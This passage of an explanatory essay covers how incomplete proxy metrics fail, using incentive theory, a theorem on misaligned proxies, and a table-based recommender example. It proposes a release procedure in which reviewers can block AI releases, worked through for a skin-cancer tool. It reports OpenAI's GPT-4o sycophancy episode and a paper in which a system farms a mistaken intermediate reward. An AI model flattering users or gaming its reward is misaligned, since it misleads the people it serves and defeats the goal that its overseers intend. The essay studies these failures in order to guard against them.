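B1 and B2 are the values of one more hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, and k is the number of hours the unmeasured task loses for each extra hour on the measured one. If B1 is 10, B2 is 8 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is 6. If B2 rises to 20, the best bonus is zero. The bonus should be closer to zero when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

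The comparison with AI has limits, because a model does not earn a salary and reinforcement learning would teach it nothing without a reward. But developers deciding how strongly to reward a measured goal should still ask how the reward will harm the unmeasured ones. OpenAI believes that its changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and this would mean that k in the formula was larger than anybody had realised.

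Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with stronger incentives in the first. For the skin-lesion tool, this suggests that developers can have recall targets, but the people who judge whether patients can question a referral should not earn bonuses for quick releases.

### A theorem about incomplete proxies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that pursuing an incomplete measure can eventually do more harm than good. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

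1. People care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
2. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can increase one attribute only by reducing another.
3. The system pursues a fixed proxy that leaves out at least one attribute and rises whenever an included attribute does.
4. The system continues until the proxy is as high as possible, or keeps raising it without limit.
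5. Any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad for people. In mathematical terms, for every level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is closed and bounded.
6. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these assumptions, the world ends up worse than any given level if the omitted attribute can fall low enough, whatever algorithm the system uses. This happens because, while an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can raise its score by reducing that attribute a little and using the freed resources for an attribute in the proxy.

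Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and none of them can fall below zero. The system always uses all the resources, raising revenue and engagement equally and reducing diversity and well-being equally.

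| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well, and a team that checked the results early would reasonably trust it. After the third row, every gain in the proxy reduces the true value. The last 0.1-point gain in the proxy lowers the true value by about 1.9 points. The loss stops there because no attribute here can fall below zero. The unlimited loss in the theorem requires an attribute that can keep getting worse.

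OpenAI combined the thumbs-up signal with other signals and stopped training before the score reached its maximum. The case therefore does not meet all the theorem's assumptions, and the theorem does not prove that sycophancy was inevitable. But the example shows how a signal that was helpful at first could become harmful when the company gave it more weight. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the change as a shift in focus from whether an answer helps the customer to whether it immediately pleases them.

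A proxy can also fail because it rewards a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small error of this kind can cause severe misalignment. Suppose reaching the real goal earns 100 points but is possible only once every 1,000 steps, and the designers mistakenly give 5 points for every step spent at an intermediate stage. A system that stays at that stage averages 5 points per step, compared with about 0.1 for one that pursues the goal. Users' approval could fail as a proxy in a similar way, because a model can earn it repeatedly without solving anyone's problem.

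Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to prevent the system from changing the omitted attributes, which is difficult if nobody has listed them. The other is to update the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever people most need more of at the time. In the example, that means raising revenue and engagement first, then stopping when all four attributes reach 5. This works only if the system does not waste resources and changes slowly enough for people to react. For a team releasing software, this favours small updates, fresh checks after each one and a quick way to roll back.

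### When a formula does better than judgement

Research on prediction gives little reason to favour experts' impressions over metrics as a general rule. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies in which people and a fixed rule for combining information, such as a statistical equation, had predicted the same outcomes in health and behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal.

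The formula also did better than more experienced people, and its advantage was larger when people had information from interviews. That should worry anyone who relies on testers' impressions of a conversation. The advantage is less clear in medical diagnosis, where the few direct comparisons suggest that rules rarely do better than doctors. Any differences are probably due to different thresholds for calling a result positive.

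Experts can also be wrong about sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers how advice from a chatbot would affect people who were leaning towards opposite choices, and 82.3% expected it to push them further apart. In the experiment, with 1,500 participants, the advice brought people 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A more sycophantic version had a weaker effect, but still did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Participants also found that version less useful and less enjoyable. The decisions were mostly economic, so the results may not apply to somebody in distress, but they are a good reason to test a concern before making a permanent decision based on it.

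However, the studies that Grove and colleagues collected all concerned questions with a known outcome, because the predictions could not be scored without one. They show that people are often worse than a formula at combining evidence about such questions, but not that a formula can answer a question its designers left out. None of OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 measured sycophancy, so no way of combining their results could have revealed it, but the testers had noticed something that the tests missed.

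The psychologist Paul Meehl, who favoured formulas over human judgement, made a similar exception in 1954. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg, the observer should overrule the formula. Meehl warned that people see such exceptions too often, so a team needs a way to check whether a concern is based on a decisive fact, like the broken leg, or only on an impression.

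Neither a permanent veto nor ignoring the reviewers is a good rule, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 100 versions of a system pass every metric, but 10 have a hidden fault. Reviewers raise concerns about 8 of the faulty versions and 18 of the 90 good ones, so only 8 of their 26 concerns (31%) are justified. A permanent veto would stop 18 good versions, while ignoring the reviewers would let through 8 faulty ones that they had noticed. A short block gives the team time to find out which of the 26 versions are faulty.

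### A procedure for release decisions

It follows that metrics should decide the questions they cover, while people should be able to stop a release to raise a question that the metrics do not cover. Before each release, the team should record which of these four situations it is in:

| Required metrics | Reviewers | Decision | Example for the skin tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | No serious concern | Release, and keep monitoring | The tool passes the final test, and the panel is satisfied |
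| All pass | Serious concern | Block for a limited time and investigate | Doctors say that a new screen makes them stop looking at the skin |
| At least one fails | No serious concern | Do not release; fix the tool or the test | The tool misses 24 melanomas when the plan allows 21, but dermatologists like it |
| At least one fails | Serious concern | Do not release; check whether both have the same cause | Recall falls on dark skin, and doctors notice odd results on dark skin |

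In the first situation, the reviewers should try the new version on ordinary cases before release and sign a statement that they have no serious concern, even if nobody has raised an objection.

In the third case, reviewers' approval cannot turn a failure into a pass. If they believe the test is broken, they can propose an amendment under the plan's usual rules. The same rule applies when two metrics disagree, such as when a system fails an offline test but does well in a trial with users. The trial can settle the disagreement only if the plan allowed for this beforehand and the trial is large enough to detect the harm.

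The second situation needs the most detailed rules. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals doesn't specify who can start a block or how long it lasts. The following rules are one way to fill those gaps for the skin tool, and the time limits are only suggestions.

**Who may block.** Any member of the panel of doctors and patients can start a block alone, as can the auditor or the named owner of a soft goal. Other staff and patients can take a concern to any of them. Starting a block does not require a majority, because at first only one person may have noticed the problem. Both the auditor and a majority of the panel must agree to lift the block. Developers and managers can give evidence but do not vote.

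**What they must write down.** A feeling that something is off is enough for the first two working days. During that time, a developer and a reviewer look through real cases together for examples. To continue the block, the person who raised the concern must then complete a one-page record that states:

- what they saw, with at least one example
- who could be harmed, and how seriously
- which goal is at risk, and why the existing tests would miss the problem
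- what evidence would settle the question, and what result would lift the block.

They should write the last item before the investigation starts, for the same reason a team sets its pass marks before a test. But asking for the whole record on the first day would probably have discouraged the GPT-4o testers from speaking up, since they could say only that the model felt slightly off.

The block stays in place during the investigation, which can take up to ten working days. The auditor can extend the investigation once by another ten. If the question is still open after that, the block remains only if the concern involves serious harm or a constraint. Otherwise, the practices can release the version to a few doctors and watch for the problem. This rule prevents managers from waiting out serious concerns, without giving each reviewer a permanent veto over every release.

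Blocking a release also delays its benefits. Suppose that the tool's 10,000 patients come over one year, and that a new version would find 2 more of every 100 melanomas. During a two-week block, the old version would miss an average of about 0.08 melanomas that the new one would have found, or one for every 13 such blocks. That delay is reasonable when investigating a serious concern. If the old version has a dangerous fault that the new one corrects, the auditor and panel can shorten the investigation, or the practices can stop using the tool until the investigation ends.

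The auditor logs every block and whether the investigation confirmed the concern. After a few years, the practices will know how often their reviewers are right, which nobody can tell from the GPT-4o case. If most concerns of a certain kind prove unfounded, the practices can look for a quicker way to investigate them, but a reviewer should not lose the right to block because of false alarms.

### Turning a concern into a test

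Suppose that version 2.0 of the skin tool passes every metric in the plan. When the doctor does not refer a patient, the tool also prints a note to tell the patient that it found no sign of cancer. In a small trial, 91% of patients like the note, compared with 78% for the practices' old leaflet. But a patient on the panel finds the note too comforting and starts a block.

On the second day, the patient and a developer find the reason. The old leaflet told patients to come back if the mark changed, but the new note does not. For patients whose melanoma the tool has missed, coming back is the best chance of an early diagnosis. Nobody had put telling patients when to return on the original list of goals. The satisfaction score cannot reveal the problem and may even rise because of it, since reassured patients are likely to be satisfied.

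The concern is only about the note, so the practices can release the new model with the old leaflet while they investigate. Releasing the two changes separately also makes it easier to find the cause of any later problem.

The patient and the auditor agree in the record to lift the block only if the new note is no more than 10 percentage points worse than the leaflet. The practices then give each of 200 patients either the note or the leaflet at random, and ask what they would do if the mark grew. Of the 100 patients given the leaflet, 84 say they would come back within a month, compared with 62 of the 100 given the note. The difference is 22 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 34, which confirms the concern.

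The developers rewrite the note to explain that the tool can miss cancers and that patients should return if the mark grows, bleeds or changes colour. In a second trial with 200 new patients, 86 of 100 say they would return with the rewritten note and 84 of 100 with the leaflet. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 points worse than the leaflet to 12 points better. This is within the agreed limit, so the auditor and panel lift the block.

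The team then adds the new goal to its plan and two checks to the server. The first blocks any version whose note for unreferred patients lacks the agreed advice. The second blocks any change to the wording until the team has recorded a successful trial with new patients. The developers deliberately submit the original comforting note to make sure that both checks block it.

The checks still rely on a proxy, because patients who say they would return may not do so. The practices should search the cancer register each year for melanomas in patients they did not refer, and find out how long each patient waited before coming back. If patients given the note wait longer than patients given the leaflet did, the panel should reopen the concern, even if every version has passed both checks.
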